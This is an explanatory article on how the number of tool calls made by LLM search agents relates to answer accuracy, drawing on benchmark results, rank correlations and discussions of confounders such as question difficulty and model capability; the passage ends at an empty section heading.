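# Tool-Call Counts and Answer Quality in LLM Search Agents

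## What does a searching agent do, and what does its call count record?

A search agent is a large language model (LLM) that has access to a search tool and chooses how many times to use it before answering a question. Products such as OpenAI Deep Research work this way. An older design, retrieval-augmented generation, runs one search on the user's question, adds the results to the model's input and has the model answer from them. A search agent can read the results and search again with a better query, which helps when the facts are spread across several documents. Each request the agent sends to a tool is a tool call. Its call count is the number of calls it makes on one question, or the average over many questions.

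Agents differ widely in how many tool calls they make. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models the same 830 hard questions and the same search tool. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question, while the open model Qwen3-32B averaged about one. A higher count does not necessarily mean more thorough research. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) criticize the routine treatment of long runs and heavy tool use as strengths. Whether they are strengths depends partly on what the count includes and partly on what is being compared.

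### The search loop

Liu and Zhu define the loop formally. At step *t*, the model receives a history *h*ₜ, which contains the question and all its earlier reasoning, tool calls and results. It then generates reasoning and an action. If the action is a tool call, the tool runs and the result is added to the history for step *t* + 1. If the action is an answer, the run ends. Because the model samples its output, two runs on the same question can differ in length.

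*A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) logs small open agents that search by writing text. The model writes its query between a pair of search markers. The surrounding program extracts the query, sends it to the retriever (the system that returns documents) and pastes the documents into the text, and the model continues writing from there. The run ends when the model writes an answer between answer markers, and nothing outside the model checks whether the evidence was sufficient.

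In this invented example, which uses real facts, an agent is asked what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize, a leading architecture award. This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires chaining facts from several documents. The agent has to identify the architect before it can look up the prize.

| Search | Query | What comes back | What the model does next |
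|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney Opera House architect Pritzker Prize year | A page on the building's opening in 1973 and a page on the founding of the prize in 1979 | Neither page names the architect, so it splits the question in two |
| 2 | who designed the Sydney Opera House | A page on the Danish architect Jørn Utzon, who won the design competition in 1957 | It has the name and turns to the prize |
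| 3 | Jørn Utzon Pritzker Prize | A page on the 2003 award to Utzon | It answers "2003" |

The call count is three. Two calls each returned a document needed for the answer and the other returned nothing useful, but all three count equally.

### What goes into the count

Many set-ups return only the opening of each document, and some offer a second tool for reading the full text. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 such a tool, it made on average 10.0 searches and 1.9 document reads per question, so its average call count is 10.0 if only searches are counted and 11.9 if reads are included. Liu and Zhu log searches and reads separately. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), which studies the search tools built into commercial models, counts one outbound request as one search, however many pages the provider's system opens behind it. OpenAI's developer documentation uses a single label, "web_search_call",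 for searching, opening a page and looking up a phrase within a page, so a count of those items combines three different actions.

Agents can also send several queries at once. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about football matches between 1990 and 1994. An agent limited to one call per step put the referee, yellow cards, substitutions and years into a single query and got poor results. An agent with parallel calls sent separate queries for referees at the 1990 and 1994 World Cups. It made those two calls in one turn, which is one round of reasoning and results.

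Comparisons between models depend a good deal on whether one counts queries or turns. In Liu and Zhu's data, gpt-oss-120b sent 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took 3.0 times as many turns. Models also differ in how often they send several queries in one turn. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), where the models searched a library of mathematical theorems, GPT-5.4 sent three searches at once in 77% of its search turns, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never sent more than one.

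Some search calls fail. Liu and Zhu found that 11.3% of the search calls by Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, were malformed and never reached the retriever, because the agent wrapped its query in a list and the tool accepted only plain text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, a failed search counts toward the search limit but is not billed. Under the same rules, a search that works but matches no pages returns an empty result and isn't treated as a failure. Pezzuti and colleagues likewise keep empty results in their logs.

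Some calls don't appear in the response the user receives. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let the model run searches from inside code it writes to filter the results, and a developer can have those searches left out of the response. OpenAI's record of a search usually, but not always, includes the queries.

An external limit can also cut a count short. The search budget is the maximum number of calls an agent may make. Kale allowed two, so his two-call group includes both questions on which the model had finished searching and questions on which it might have continued. Liu and Zhu set a much looser limit of 128 turns and 150 minutes, but a run can also end when the accumulated text overflows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Overflow is the main reason 38.0% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs stopped without an answer, and those runs still contribute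 to its average.

The order of agents by search count can depend on whether the mean or the median is used. Liu and Zhu report that DeepSeek V4 Pro made slightly more searches than Tongyi DeepResearch by the mean (29 against 28) but considerably fewer by the median (21 against 30).

Published totals do not always add up either, so small differences between call counts deserve little weight. Kale reports that GPT-5 made one call on 178 questions about recent events and two calls on 87, which comes to 352, but his cost table lists 439. Pezzuti and colleagues list 18,400 search calls for one agent on some 7,400 questions from the multi-hop benchmark HotpotQA. That is about 2.5 calls per question, yet they give a mean run length of 1.36 search rounds.

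### Measuring the answer and the evidence

The strictest measure of answer quality is exact match, which gives an answer 1 if it equals the reference answer, usually after some tidying of capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. Kale also accepts a list of checked variants. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If an agent answers "in 2003" and the reference is "2003", the answer scores 0 on exact match, but *P* is 1/2 and *R* is 1, so F1 is 2/3.

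Neither measure works well for long or freely worded answers, so many studies use a second language model as a judge to mark each answer right or wrong. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that their judge agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, which leaves about one verdict in six in dispute. Judges can also be too strict. Liu and Zhu estimate that 19.9% of the answers marked wrong for the model Kimi K2.6 differed from the reference only in small details or contained the correct answer with extra text around it.

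When a question has no answer, the right response is to abstain, or decline to give a definite answer. Xie and colleagues count an agent as abstaining if it answers "I don't know", points out the problem with the question, or offers partial information without committing to an answer. Half of their 1,188 test questions are unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", and they report accuracy separately for the two halves. A study that uses only answerable questions cannot detect whether searching leads an agent to give confident answers to unanswerable ones.

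Evidence recall is the share of the needed documents that the agent retrieved at some point in the run, so it measures the search rather than the answer. In the Sydney example it is 0 after the first search, 1/2 after the second and 1 after the third. To compute it, someone must establish which documents are needed. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours on this and ended with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question. They also marked the "gold" documents that contain the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question. High recall does not guarantee a right answer. For all six agents that Liu and Zhu tested, average recall of the gold documents was 4.6 to 14.0 percentage points higher than accuracy.

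### Too much searching and too little

Over-searching means making calls that do not improve the answer, either because the agent could already answer correctly or because searching cannot supply the answer. Under-searching means answering without a search, or stopping, when further search would have improved the answer. Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the agent had searched more or less. This cannot be read from a log, and researchers approximate it in different ways.

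Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, studied two small agents step by step. To measure over-searching, they asked the model to answer the sub-question behind each search using only its memory and the preceding text. R1-Searcher could do so for 20.2% of its searches and Search-R1 for 27.7%. To measure under-searching, they checked the steps without a search and found errors in 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's. This second measure is loose, since a search would not necessarily have corrected the error.

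*MetaRAG* (2026) defines over-searching as searching when the model estimates that it can already answer, and under-searching as answering when it estimates that it can't yet. In one case, the first search identified Toby Kebbell as an actor in both *Dead Man's Shoes* and *Kong: Skull Island*, but the agent kept searching, switched to Tom Hiddleston and got the answer wrong. The weakness of this approach is that the model's estimate can be wrong.

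Xie and colleagues define over-searching across a whole set of questions, as the point where accuracy levels off while the resources used for searching keep increasing. They don't judge single runs, because a model may be right for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers as results come in.

An over-search rate means little without its unit, because counting by question and counting by search can give very different figures. *SAAS* (2026) reports both rates for an agent named StepSearch. It searched on 99.9% of the questions it could have answered without searching, but only 24.3% of its individual searches were redundant.

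Over-searching and under-searching depend on the question, the agent and the retriever. A model that already knows that Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House doesn't need the second search in the table, but a model that doesn't know this would have to guess without it. If the retriever had returned Utzon's biography for the first query, neither later search would have been needed. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller reduction in searches when they replaced BM25, a retriever that matches words, with one that matches meaning. GPT-5's searches fell from 23.2 to 21.7 per question, while its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%.

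Even one search is too many for some questions, such as Xie and colleagues' example of who will be president of the United States in 2075. But *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) reports that on 18 of 120 questions, the first search missed the needed document and a later one found it.

### Three ways to compare

A between-agent comparison looks at the average call counts of different agents alongside their accuracies. In Chen and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-5 averaged 22 searches and answered 70.1% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B averaged one search and answered 10.4% correctly. But the two models also differ in training, stored knowledge and how well they reason about what they find. Any of these differences could explain both GPT-5's extra searches and its higher accuracy.

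A within-agent comparison groups one agent's questions by how much it searched on each, so each group contains different questions. On questions about settled facts, Kale found that GPT-5-mini was right 94.3% of the time when it made no search, 85.7% when it made one and 65.2% when it made two. Search nevertheless helped overall, since accuracy on the same questions fell from 84.6% to 52.3% when Kale switched the search tool off. Presumably the model mostly skipped the search on questions it could answer without it, so the easy questions ended up in the no-search group.

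Liu and Zhu control for question difficulty by comparing different agents on the same question. When the agents disagreed, those that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average. Liu and Zhu do not conclude that searching caused the errors. An agent that cannot find the evidence keeps searching, so a long search is at least as much a symptom of failure as a cause.

An intervention changes how much an agent searches while keeping the model and the questions the same. Kale's on-off test is a coarse intervention. Xie and colleagues raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 rounds of searching, and Lin and colleagues forced an agent to stop and answer after a set number of turns. Neither harder questions nor a more capable model can explain a change in accuracy in these tests, so apart from chance variation between runs, the change must come from the searching. This is why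 only an intervention shows what an extra search causes.

A higher limit allows an agent to search more but does not force it to. With a limit of 100 turns and one call per turn, Lin and colleagues' agent made 45.7 calls on average. An experiment that raises the limit therefore measures the effect of allowing more searches, averaged over many questions on which the agent would have stopped anyway.

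Some experiments also change more than the amount of searching. Reasoning effort is a setting on some models that controls how much they think before answering. When Chen and colleagues raised it from low to high on gpt-oss-20b, searches per question rose from 1.9 to 23.9 and accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. The model also reasoned longer between searches, so the gain in accuracy can't all be attributed to the extra searches.

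## Do agents that search more answer better than agents that search less?

In the *BrowseComp-Plus* results, agents that search more usually answer more questions correctly, but the link is weak or missing on three other benchmarks with call counts for 13 or more models. These results all compare different agents, so even the strong link in *BrowseComp-Plus* does not show that the extra searches caused the extra correct answers.

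### Ten agents and one document collection

*BrowseComp-Plus* is a modified version of OpenAI's BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. Agents normally attempt BrowseComp on the live web, where pages change and search engines rank them differently. Chen and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They kept the 830 questions for which annotators could confirm the supporting documents, then added distractors by splitting each question into about seven simpler queries and collecting the pages Google returned.

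Every agent used the same search tool, which returned five documents per search and showed the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document has the answer in those first 512 tokens. The agents received the same instructions, except for Search-R1, which kept the prompt from its training.

The table shows results with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a retriever that matches by meaning. The last column comes from the paper's 2026 conference version, for which Chen and colleagues also asked each model the questions without giving it a search tool.

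| Agent | Searches per question | Evidence recall | Accuracy | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 7.80% | 10.36% | 0.96% |
| Search-R1-32B | 1.69 | 10.17% | 10.36% | 0.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.04 | 35.31% | 28.67% | 7.47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.67 | 36.89% | 35.42% | 3.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.03 | 47.33% | 36.75% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.77 | 40.19% | 33.01% | 3.13% |
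| Claude Opus 4 | 10.24 | 50.84% | 36.14% | 2.42% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 18.35 | 52.63% | 42.89% | 3.13% |
| GPT-5 | 21.74 | 78.98% | 70.12% | 26.18% |
| o3 | 23.97 | 73.24% | 63.49% | 19.52% |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely the agents' ranking by number of searches matches their ranking by accuracy. It is calculated as ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Here Σ*d*² is 12.5 and *n* is 10, so ρ = 1 − 75/990, or about 0.92. With BM25 as the retriever, ρ is 0.86.

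The table covers only ten agents, and they aren't a random sample. Four come from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google, and the other two both build on Qwen models, so the table contains fewer than ten independent cases. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.69 to 0.98, which would rule out zero correlation.

The correlation also depends mostly on the gaps between three clusters: two agents that hardly search, five that make 6 to 10 searches, and three that make 18 or more. In the middle cluster, every agent except Gemini 2.5 Pro scores between 33.0% and 36.8%. Sampling error on 830 questions is about three percentage points either way, so the order of those four is not reliable.

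Adding the small open model gpt-oss-20B, run at high reasoning effort, to the ten agents lowers ρ to 0.78 and widens the interval to roughly 0.32 to 0.94. It searched almost exactly as much as o3 but answered only 34.6% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-4.1 did with 8.67 searches.

A larger set of results suggests that the link weakens at higher search counts. These results come from the *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* of Tevatron, a document retrieval toolkit, where other teams can submit agents. The leaderboard mainly uses a different judge model from the paper, so its accuracies differ slightly. By February 2026, Tevatron's data had 26 entries with the Qwen3-Embedding-8B retriever, and ρ across all of them is 0.86. No entry averages between 14 and 17 searches, so the set divides naturally there. ρ is 0.81 among the 15 entries below the gap but only 0.05 among the 11 above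 it. For example, SearchAgent-Zero made 38 searches per question and got 38.0% right, while GPT-5 made 22 and got 71.7% right. Several entries are the same model at different settings, so there are fewer independent cases than entries.

Agents that make very few searches should have low accuracy on this benchmark because each search returns five documents, fewer than the average question needs. An agent that searches once will usually miss part of the evidence, even if its query is excellent. This limit does not affect agents that search 20 or 40 times.

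### Searching more and finding more

Accuracy correlates more closely with evidence recall than with the number of searches. For the ten agents in the table, the rank correlation between recall and accuracy is 0.97, and adding gpt-oss-20B lowers it only to 0.93. gpt-oss-20B retrieved 49.3% of the evidence documents with 24 searches, while Claude Sonnet 4 retrieved 47.3% with nine. Their accuracies are about two points apart. GPT-5 made slightly fewer searches than gpt-oss-20B but retrieved 79.0% of the evidence and was twice as accurate.

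Accuracy can also rise while the number of searches falls. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with a better retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, all ten agents became more accurate and nine, including GPT-5, searched less. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 both more than doubled their accuracy while making about one fewer search.

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of accuracy rising without more searches. Chen and colleagues tested it with BM25 and then with three Qwen3 retrievers of increasing size. It made about 0.9 searches per question with each retriever, while its accuracy rose from 3.5% with BM25 to 4.1%, 7.8% and 10.4% with the Qwen3 retrievers. Accuracy rose because the searches returned more of the evidence. With the full question as the query, BM25 returns 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B returns 14.5%.

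The retriever test is an intervention on the quality of the search results, so it shows that better results cause better answers. It doesn't show that searching less helps, since the agents presumably searched less because they found what they needed sooner.

Weak agents might fail because they don't find the evidence or because they can't use it. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave two models all the evidence documents for each question to answer from. GPT-4.1 got 93.49% right and Qwen3-32B got 83.25%, a gap of about 10 points, compared with 25 when the models had to search for themselves. Some of those 10 points have little to do with reasoning, because on 50 questions (6%) the documents were too long for Qwen3-32B's context window. Most of Qwen3-32B's disadvantage therefore seems to arise while it is looking for evidence.

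This test changes more than whether the model has the right documents, though. It also removes the distractors, and the models evidently received full documents, since six 512-token openings would not overflow a context window. Full text itself helps, as GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it had to search but could also open whole documents. The test also doesn't show that Qwen3-32B would have found the evidence if it had searched more, because it might have sent 20 poor queries.

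### Results on other benchmarks

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) also found in *SciExplore* that systems that search more score higher. Their 103 expert-written tasks include tracing an entry through scientific databases, identifying a paper from a vague description, restoring missing citations and building a comparison table from many papers. GPT-5.1 with a search tool made fewer than two searches per question and scored 21.6% overall. Three "deep research" agents, built for long searches, scored between 36.9% and 49.4%. Tang and colleagues conclude that search intensity is crucial for scientific work.

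Tang and colleagues' conclusion is stronger than their data support. They show the search counts only in a chart, report no correlation coefficient, and tested only six systems that could search. Gemini 3 Pro with an ordinary search tool scored 46.5%, higher than two of the three deep research agents, although they write that deep research agents consistently outperform the rest. Their tasks probably also favor persistence, because they kept only those that annotators could not solve with a search engine within ten minutes.

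Three benchmarks provide average counts for more models:

- *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of web search with 1,884 questions and 15 models. Many of the questions concern obscure subjects or require several steps.
- Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LIVENEWSBENCH*, ran 13 models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. Each model could make up to five searches and visit up to five pages.
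- Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, gave 13 models 413 questions about US law. An answer is correct only if it meets every criterion set by the attorneys who wrote the question and its cited sources check out. The call count here covers all tools, including those for opening and consulting documents.

| Results | Agents or entries | Average calls, lowest to highest | Rank correlation with accuracy |
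|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main results | 10 | 0.9 to 24.0 | 0.92 |
| Tevatron, same retriever | 26 | 0.9 to 41.9 | 0.86 |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | 15 | 3.2 to 4.7 | 0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13 | 1.6 to 3.9 | 0.13 |
| Drozdov and colleagues | 13 | 21.5 to 112.3 | −0.03 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how much search counts vary between models. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the heaviest searcher made only 1.6 more searches per question than the lightest, so other differences between models can easily hide any effect. Zhang and colleagues' limit of five searches also narrows the range. With so few models, a single one can also change the correlation considerably. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, 83.8%, with a below-average 3.39 searches, and without it the correlation would be 0.45. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the small model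 Llama 3.1 8B searched the most but answered only 11% of the questions correctly, and without it the correlation would be 0.44.

The number of calls gave no indication of which models would do well in the legal results, and a narrow range can't explain this, because the highest count was five times the lowest. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 42.9%, with 28.7 calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112.3 calls and scored 15.5%. Kimi K2.6 made 86 web searches per question, about ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.8, which made eight or nine. Being able to search still made a large difference. When Drozdov and colleagues took the tools away, every model did worse and accuracy fell by 22.5 points on average.

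How agents use search results may be more informative than how often they search. In Zhang and colleagues' data, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the number of pages an agent visited, and a much lower one with the number of searches. In the legal data, the number of authorities (statutes, cases and other legal sources) that an agent cites has a correlation of 0.90, partly because the scoring requires correct answers to cite particular authorities. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), seven models working in the same framework made similar numbers of searches but differed substantially in how many pages they retrieved and opened, a difference that search counts leave out.

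### Tokens, tool calls and model choice

Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent divides a research task among several subagents, which search in parallel. Anthropic found that three factors explained 95% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. Token usage, roughly the amount of text the models processed, explained 80% by itself. The other two factors were the number of tool calls and the choice of model.

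"Explained" here refers to the share of the differences in performance that a statistical model fitted to the data can reproduce from the listed factors, whether or not those factors caused the differences. Tool calls and model choice together added 15 percentage points to what tokens alone explained, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each added.

Each search adds text for the model to process, so tool calls and tokens tend to rise together, and the 80% for tokens includes any share that tool calls could also explain. If Anthropic had started with tool calls, they might have explained a large share by themselves too, so the 80% doesn't show that they matter little. Anthropic also doesn't report how many runs it analyzed, which models it included or whether each data point was a question, a run or a whole configuration.

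Anthropic reports a larger performance gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

### Ability and product design

Search counts and accuracy could be correlated even if extra searches did nothing. A capable model writes valid tool calls, notices which facts are still missing and keeps track of what it has tried. These abilities let it sustain a long search, and they also help it write good queries and draw the right conclusion from the results. Better models would then search more and answer better, but making a weaker model search as much would not make it as accurate.

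Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both averaged 2.9 searches per question, but Kimi K2 Thinking answered 48.0% of questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K2 Thinking also failed to format its search or page-visit requests correctly on 44% of questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Drozdov and colleagues found that longer answers went with higher accuracy across their 13 models, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. They attribute this to the models' underlying capability, because GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with one of the shortest average answers. A correlation between search counts and accuracy could also reflect capability.

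Stored knowledge also complicates the *BrowseComp-Plus* results. Without any search tool, GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 19.5%, while no other model got above 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained both models on BrowseComp questions. GPT-5 and o3 also searched the most of any models in the table. Subtracting each model's accuracy without search from its accuracy with search barely changes the models' order (ρ = 0.94), but it makes the differences at the top much smaller. GPT-5's lead over gpt-oss-120B shrinks from 27 percentage points to 4.

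The subtraction is only a rough correction, because partial knowledge also makes searching easier. Tang and colleagues observed that agents often guess the answer from memory and then search to check the guess. A model that guesses better needs fewer searches to reach the same answer, which would weaken the link between search counts and accuracy.

Product design affects both numbers too. Anthropic's instructions for its research system set aside 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding and 10 to 15 per subagent for direct comparisons. These instructions partly determine the system's call count, so they also affect comparisons with products whose developers chose different ones. A comparison can also depend on whether it counts queries or searches. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) counted 247 queries in 18 runs of an OpenAI agent and 203 in 18 runs of an Anthropic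 agent. But the OpenAI agent could put several queries into one search, so counting searches would give a different comparison.

The same model can perform very differently in different search programs. GPT-5.2 answered 74.0% of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly in their own program and 90.0% through OpenAI's official search service. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 82.0% in their program to 40.0% through Anthropic's service. Zhang and colleagues can only speculate about the reasons, because the official services had no fixed search limit and the researchers could not see how they worked.

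Two models on the *BrowseComp-Plus* leaderboard became more accurate between runs with the same retriever, one while searching more and the other while searching less. Between August and December 2025, gpt-oss-120B at high effort went from 18 searches per question and 44.1% accuracy to 42 searches and 57.0%. Between September and December, Tongyi DeepResearch went from 30 searches and 44.5% accuracy to 17 searches and 51.9%. The column for the program around the model is blank in all four entries, so the data don't explain either change. GPT-5-mini has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 80%, with only six search calls per question. However, that entry uses a search system from its submitter, openJiuwen, and one call to it may do more work than one query to an ordinary retriever.

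## Within one agent, do longer searches end in better answers?

Longer searches usually do not end in better answers. An agent tends to search longest on the questions it gets wrong. Kale found this pattern for GPT-5-mini, and it holds for most of the agents that researchers have checked. Hard questions lead to both long searches and wrong answers, so the pattern does not show that extra searches do harm.

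### Searches behind right and wrong answers

In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 300 questions about Korean culture, places and institutions. Native speakers wrote and checked the questions, each of which involves at least four steps or four constraints. One asks for the thirteenth poem in a poet's tenth collection, and the agent must identify the poet from a question in a 2018 mock exam. The models could make up to ten searches per question.

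| Model | Accuracy | Average searches when right | Average searches when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.67% | 7.09 | 9.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.67% | 7.88 | 9.51 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.67% | 8.23 | 9.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.00% | 7.47 | 9.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.33% | 5.20 | 8.10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.00% | 8.11 | 9.69 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.33% | 5.26 | 6.73 |
| K-EXAONE-236B-A23B | 10.33% | 8.35 | 9.45 |
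| A.X-4.0 | 5.33% | 2.38 | 1.43 |
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B | 2.33% | 6.71 | 6.84 |

Eight of the ten models averaged at least one more search on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B showed almost no difference, but it got only seven questions right, too few for a useful comparison.

A.X-4.0 is the exception, since it searched more for its right answers than for its wrong ones. It averaged only about 1.5 searches per question, and Lee and colleagues observed that it often settled on a plausible search result before checking all the constraints. When an agent usually stops this early, its longer searches may simply be those in which it did more of the necessary work. The difference is uncertain, though, because it is based on 16 right answers.

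Other studies find similar gaps. For the six agents Liu and Zhu tested, runs that ended in a wrong answer or no answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a main agent hands parts of a question to subagents. It mostly called subagents three to five times on the BrowseComp questions it got right, while the counts for questions it got wrong spread much higher.

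Some failed searches are short, however. The 1,243 failed runs from eight agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 36.7 tool calls but ranged from 3 to 201.

### Accuracy at different search lengths

Averages for right and wrong answers do not show whether accuracy falls steadily as searches get longer. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped runs of their agent, AgentFounder, by number of tool calls, in steps of eight. Accuracy was generally high in runs with few calls and averaged 17.5% in runs with more than 40. It also dropped from 81.3% to 66.7% when the agent made no calls, although very few runs fell into that group.

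Su and colleagues suggest that the high accuracy of short runs reflects better planning. But their groups combine four benchmarks of differing difficulty. AgentFounder made many calls on the English version of BrowseComp, where it got 39.9% right, and fewer on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where it got 72.8% right. The long runs therefore include a larger share of BrowseComp questions, which would lower their accuracy even if run length made no difference within either benchmark. The counts also include calls to run code and read files.

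Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025) avoid this mixing in *Am I on the Right Track?* by using a single benchmark, 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia. They ran the small agents Search-R1 and R1-Searcher with three retrievers: BM25, BM25 with the MonoT5 model reordering its top 20 results, and E5, which matches by meaning. For each combination, they calculated the rank correlation between the number of search rounds on a question and the F1 score of the answer.

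| Agent | Retriever | Average search rounds | Average F1 | Correlation between rounds and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | BM25 | 2.52 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| Search-R1 | MonoT5 | 2.19 | 0.47 | −0.30 |
| Search-R1 | E5 | 2.00 | 0.57 | −0.32 |
| R1-Searcher | BM25 | 2.20 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| R1-Searcher | MonoT5 | 2.03 | 0.29 | −0.15 |
| R1-Searcher | E5 | 1.99 | 0.37 | −0.11 |

All six correlations are negative, but none is strong. Even at the strongest, −0.32, the two rankings share only about 10% of their variation (the square of the correlation). The number of rounds therefore predicts poorly whether any particular answer is right.

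A correlation can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. *Search-P1* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports how many searches its agent made in successful and failed runs, with a limit of four. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model made three or more searches in 19.8% of its successful runs and 35.7% of its failed runs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 25.9% of its successful runs and 40.9% of its failed runs.

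On four public multi-hop benchmarks, failures were also more likely than successes to involve only one search. On MuSiQue, for example, 31.2% of the larger model's failures stopped after one search, compared with 18.5% of its successes. Combining these shares with the model's overall accuracy on each benchmark gives its approximate accuracy at each search length:

| Benchmark | One search | Two searches | Three or more |
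|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 66% | 50% | 31% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 38% | 55% | 34% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 14% | 34% | 17% |

On Natural Questions, where one search is often enough, accuracy falls with each additional search. On the two multi-hop benchmarks, it peaks at two searches. Many of the one-search runs probably stopped before finding all the facts, while many of the longer runs probably had trouble finding them. These two kinds of failure would largely cancel out in a single correlation between search count and accuracy.

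### Difficult questions

Question difficulty is a confounder because it affects both search length and answer quality. A hard question takes more searches because the agent has more facts to find or more candidates to rule out. The agent is also less likely to answer it correctly, however long it searches.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *LoHoSearch* that harder questions take more calls. They built 544 questions from a network of links between Wikipedia pages, choosing clues that each fit many possible people, places or works, so an agent has to check and eliminate more candidates than on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.84% of BrowseComp questions correctly but only 10.02% of the new ones.

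Zhao and colleagues then counted tool calls in the successful runs alone. The mean was 35 on BrowseComp and 61 on their own, harder benchmark, and the medians were 26 and 59. Failed runs therefore cannot explain the extra calls. A successful run of 50 calls would be long on BrowseComp but fairly short on the harder benchmark.

Pooling the two benchmarks would show low accuracy among the longest runs, because a large share of those runs would come from the harder questions. The same can happen within a single benchmark, since its questions also vary in difficulty. Researchers can easily separate benchmarks, but they rarely have an independent measure of how hard each question is for a particular agent.

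### When agents stop

Shorter runs also do better when the same agent attempts the same question repeatedly, so question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) used 16 runs per question and tested several ways of choosing a final answer, including taking it from the run with the fewest tool calls. For gpt-oss-120b on *BrowseComp-Plus*, this method was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for an average single run.

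Taking the shortest run also improved accuracy in four of the other five combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was the agent OpenResearcher on GAIA, where accuracy fell from 55.4% to 51.5%. Very short runs there may more often have stopped too soon, but Zhou and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Part of the selection method's gain on *BrowseComp-Plus* comes from skipping runs without an answer, which the single-run figure counts as wrong. In Liu and Zhu's separate test of gpt-oss-120b, 12.8% of runs ended without an answer. At that rate, skipping such runs would raise the single-run score from 45.2% to only about 52%, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing short runs. Taking the most common answer among the 16 runs, which also skips those without an answer, scored 66.0%.

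The likely explanation is that agents stop when they think they have the answer. Suppose an agent attempts the same question twice. In the first run, its second query happens to return the right document, and it answers after three calls. In the second, its early queries miss the document, and it guesses after 30 calls. The first run was both shorter and better because the agent found the document. Stopping the second run after three calls would not have helped, because the agent had not found anything by then.

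Liu and Zhu's data fit this explanation. For each run, they recorded when the agent last retrieved a new relevant document. In unsuccessful runs, this happened on average only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later than in successful ones, depending on the agent, but the agent then kept searching for three to six times as long. In 48% to 64% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent never retrieved a document containing the answer.

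### Weaker queries and lost evidence

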